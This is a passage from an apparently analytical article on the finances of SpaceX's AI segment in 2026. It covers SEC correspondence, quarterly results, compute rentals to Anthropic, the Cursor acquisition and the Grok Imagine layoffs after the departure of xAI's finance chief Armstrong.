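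SpaceX's silence about a test is therefore weak evidence of a failure. A company has to report a write-down, but it does not usually have to disclose that it considered a test or that its assets passed one. SEC staff expect a warning when a unit is close to failing a test, but xAI was probably not close, based on the figures above.

### What did the SEC ask?

SOC said it was waiting for the SEC to publish its correspondence with SpaceX, to see whether the staff had asked about impairment. The SEC released the letters on 13 July. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) counted 56 comments in the first letter, sent on 24 April, and four rounds of comments in all. First letters in a recent sample of 50 share offerings averaged 22 comments, with a maximum of 45. Large and complicated companies have received more, such as Alibaba, whose first letter, in 2014, had 86.

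Usvyatsky and McKenna say the staff's comments prompted SpaceX to revise its risk factors and what it said about shareholders' rights, taxes and the useful lives of its property and equipment. They also discuss whether SpaceX should have given more detail about the AI segment. Their list of main topics doesn't include impairment or the departures at xAI, though it does not cover all 56 comments.

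The question about useful lives comes closest to SOC's concern. If SpaceX assumes that a chip will last longer than it does, it spreads the cost over too many years, and the chip stays on the books at too high a value. For a company buying chips as fast as xAI was, that assumption probably affects the reported value of its assets more than any executive's departure.

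## What happened to xAI's finances after he left?

In the third quarter of 2026, the AI segment's revenue was nine times its first-quarter level, largely because SpaceX had begun renting computing capacity to xAI's competitors. The segment's operating loss halved in the second quarter and had probably disappeared by the third. Its capital expenditure doubled over the same period.

### Who took over his work?

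xAI had not publicly named a successor by early December 2026, and no news had emerged of a new job for Armstrong. Johnsen, who was running xAI's books before the June share sale, also speaks for the AI segment's results. In the second-quarter results that SpaceX (2026) published in August, the CFO's commentary credited "our new AI compute agreements" with leading an improvement in profit margins. Someone below Johnsen may be doing much of Armstrong's old job under a lesser title, since companies rarely announce such appointments.

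Several people share responsibility for the segment's spending. Musk decides how much money each segment gets, and Nicolls was in charge of xAI when The Information updated its organisation chart in May. The team building the data centres spends most of the money. Musk replaced several of its leaders with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses after concerns about civil engineering, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*.

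### Results after March

The table's first two columns come from SpaceX's August results. The third column's figures come from SpaceX's next quarterly filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), except for the operating result, which is an estimate. The first quarter was Armstrong's last full quarter as finance chief.

| AI segment, $ million | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
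|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 343 | 367 | 538 |
| AI solutions and infrastructure revenue | 475 | 2,194 | 7,022 |
| Total revenue | 818 | 2,561 | 7,560 |
| Operating result | −2,469 | −1,257 | about +200 (estimate) |
| Capital expenditure | 7,723 | 15,828 | 16,444 |

EconoTimes does not give the segment's operating result for the third quarter, and neither do Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. There are two rough ways to work it out:

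- SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which the connectivity segment made $2.37 billion. That leaves about $420 million for the space and AI segments together. If the space segment's costs were the same as in the second quarter, it made about $270 million and AI made about $150 million.
- The AI segment's costs were $4.6 billion higher than a year earlier. It lost $3.9 billion in the second half of 2025. If half of that loss fell in the third quarter of 2025, the segment made about $200 million in the third quarter of 2026.

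Both methods depend on a guess about costs, so the true figure could easily be several hundred million dollars higher or lower. The segment was probably close to breaking even.

Its spending on data centres and chips is more certain. This averaged almost $5.3 billion a month in the second quarter, a pace at which the $20 billion that xAI raised while Armstrong was CFO would have lasted less than four months. SpaceX could afford this because its share and bond sales had left it with $100 billion of cash and securities at the end of June. But it burned $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, twice its revenue, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*.

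Investors were uneasy about the spending. SpaceX's total capital expenditure in the second quarter was equivalent to $73.5 billion a year, compared with the $48.7 billion analysts had expected, according to Fortune (2026). The shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading.

Musk had hired Armstrong to help repair X's advertising business, which recovered only after Armstrong left. Advertising revenue in the second quarter was still 14% lower than a year earlier, but it rose by almost half in the third. This fits SpaceX's earlier explanation that overhauling the advertising platform had temporarily hurt sales.

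### Renting computing capacity to rivals

In May SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with xAI. Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. It also got some capacity at the newer Colossus 2, where xAI was moving its model training. Anthropic planned to use most of the capacity to run Claude for subscribers. Google is also a SpaceX customer, Gerut reported.

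Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. The payments would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), but either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Musk described it on X as a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

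In August, SpaceX's accounts showed $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from all its cloud agreements, less than a third of the headline total for Anthropic alone. The $14.1 billion counts only the period in which neither side can cancel.

The two companies later enlarged the deal, and Anthropic disclosed the new terms in October in the filing for its own share sale. Cape Fear Advisors compared them with the June version:

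| | June terms | October terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full delivery, under two agreements |
| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

Anthropic's filings show that it could pay up to $120.5 billion under agreements that run to 2029. The companies can reduce or cancel the spending under certain conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

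SpaceX can count on much less. If Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion every month from October 2026 and both agreements ended at the end of May 2027, SpaceX would receive about $25 billion, roughly a fifth of the ceiling. Even this is probably too high, because one agreement could end almost two months earlier and Anthropic may not have been receiving all the capacity in October.

Anthropic might not want to leave that soon. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the SpaceX capacity as a bridge to longer-term supplies from Google, Amazon and others, some of which will not arrive until after the SpaceX agreements could end. But Anthropic's committed spending on those supplies rises from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, so it may need SpaceX less over time.

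SpaceX already depends heavily on one customer, which it called "Customer B" and which provided 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* concluded that this was probably Anthropic. That share is about $1.5 billion, close to the $1.6 billion that SpaceX said its new cloud agreements added that quarter.

### How the rent changes the accounts

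Renting out chips that xAI already owns or leases improves the operating result quickly, because xAI bears most of their cost whether or not anyone rents them. The AI segment's revenue rose by $1.74 billion between the first and second quarters, while its costs rose by $531 million. Without the $1.6 billion from the cloud agreements, and with the same costs, the operating loss would have been almost $2.9 billion, larger than in Armstrong's last full quarter.

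Renting out chips also seems to have moved costs from one line of the accounts to another. xAI records the cost of running chips as research and development when it trains a model, and as cost of revenue when a customer rents them. In the second quarter, the segment's research and development costs fell by $201 million, while its cost of revenue rose by $650 million. Research costs probably fell because xAI rented some chips to Anthropic, not because it became thriftier.

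The segment turned positive in the second quarter on adjusted EBITDA, but that measure makes a rental business look more profitable than it is because it excludes depreciation, which was $1.9 billion that quarter. Even the operating result excludes interest on the chip leases with Valor. SpaceX owed related parties $327 million in interest for the quarter, probably mostly on those leases.

The third-quarter accounts do not show how much of the revenue came from renting. SpaceX attributed the increase mainly to new cloud agreements, its purchase of the coding company Cursor and wider use of Grok, according to EconoTimes. At the original rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion for the quarter, about half of the segment's revenue.

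AI compute rentals brought in less than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Half of that revenue was $7.3 billion, more than the AI segment earned from rentals, subscriptions and Cursor combined. The claim in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) that SpaceX makes more than half its money from these rentals therefore cannot be true of that quarter.

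### The purchase of Cursor

SpaceX bought Cursor (legally Anysphere) for $60 billion. The companies announced a partnership in April that gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor. SpaceX announced in June that it would use the option and completed the purchase around 15 August, according to Pearl (2026) in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*.

Musk wanted Cursor because xAI was behind in AI for programming. Pearl wrote that five unnamed insiders told The Information he said this to Cursor's staff at a meeting in August. Bloomberg had found in April that even xAI's employees had often used Claude for coding.

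The price was three times what xAI raised in its last share sale as an independent company. The segment's capital expenditure does not include it.

Buying Cursor could make write-downs a more serious risk for SpaceX. Musk did not control Cursor, so SpaceX records it at the price paid, which it did not do with xAI. SpaceX had $11.6 billion of goodwill at the end of June, and that would more than triple if half of Cursor's price became goodwill.

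### The November cuts

In November SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for generating images and video. People familiar with the situation told The Information that this was most of the team (The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*). A few employees stayed to keep the product running, and xAI moved resources to coding tools and an AI agent called Grok Bot, according to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*. When Musk reorganised xAI into four areas in February, Imagine was one of them.

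Later that month, Udinmwen reported that Musk had warned engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting chips. Musk also reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). The evidence for the warning and the new name is weaker than the evidence for the layoffs, which The Information reported from its own sources.

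The rental deals may be why Musk cares so much about idle chips. Anthropic's original monthly payment works out to about $5,700 for each of the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1. The real price was lower, because the payment also covered capacity at Colossus 2. But at anything near that rate, an xAI team that left 1,000 chips idle for a month would waste several million dollars in potential rent. Video generation needs a lot of computing, so Imagine was an obvious place to look for savings, although none of these reports quotes SpaceX giving that reason.

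### Did the change of finance chief matter?

The improvement began within weeks of Armstrong's exit, but the timing is poor evidence that his exit caused it. SpaceX could rent out Colossus 1 because xAI had already bought or leased the chips and was moving its own training elsewhere. Both would have been true if Armstrong had stayed, and Anthropic would have needed the capacity just as much.

Musk was closely involved in most of the later decisions. He publicly defended the short rental term and explained the Cursor purchase to its staff himself. Johnsen and SpaceX's banks were responsible for raising the cash. A subsidiary's finance chief could have argued against any of these decisions but would have had little power to stop them.

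There was still plenty of work for a finance chief. Anthropic's agreements are with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, whose finance chief would normally work out what each hour of computing costs, check that the price covers it and make sure the customer pays. They might also charge xAI's research teams for the chips they use, which would discourage waste more reliably than a threat in a group chat. Another task might be to consolidate Cursor's accounts into the group's.

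Somebody under Johnsen must have done at least some of this work. SpaceX published its second-quarter results 35 days after the quarter ended and its third-quarter results after only 20, even though it had just bought Cursor. Armstrong's absence evidently did not delay the accounts, though they could still contain errors.

Some of what happened after April may have begun while Armstrong was there. SpaceX already had large unpaid equipment bills at the end of March, so part of the second quarter's capital expenditure probably paid for earlier orders. The Cursor option came less than two weeks after the report of his exit, and negotiations over a $60 billion price would normally take longer. His experience with mergers could have been useful in those talks, but there is no report that he took part.
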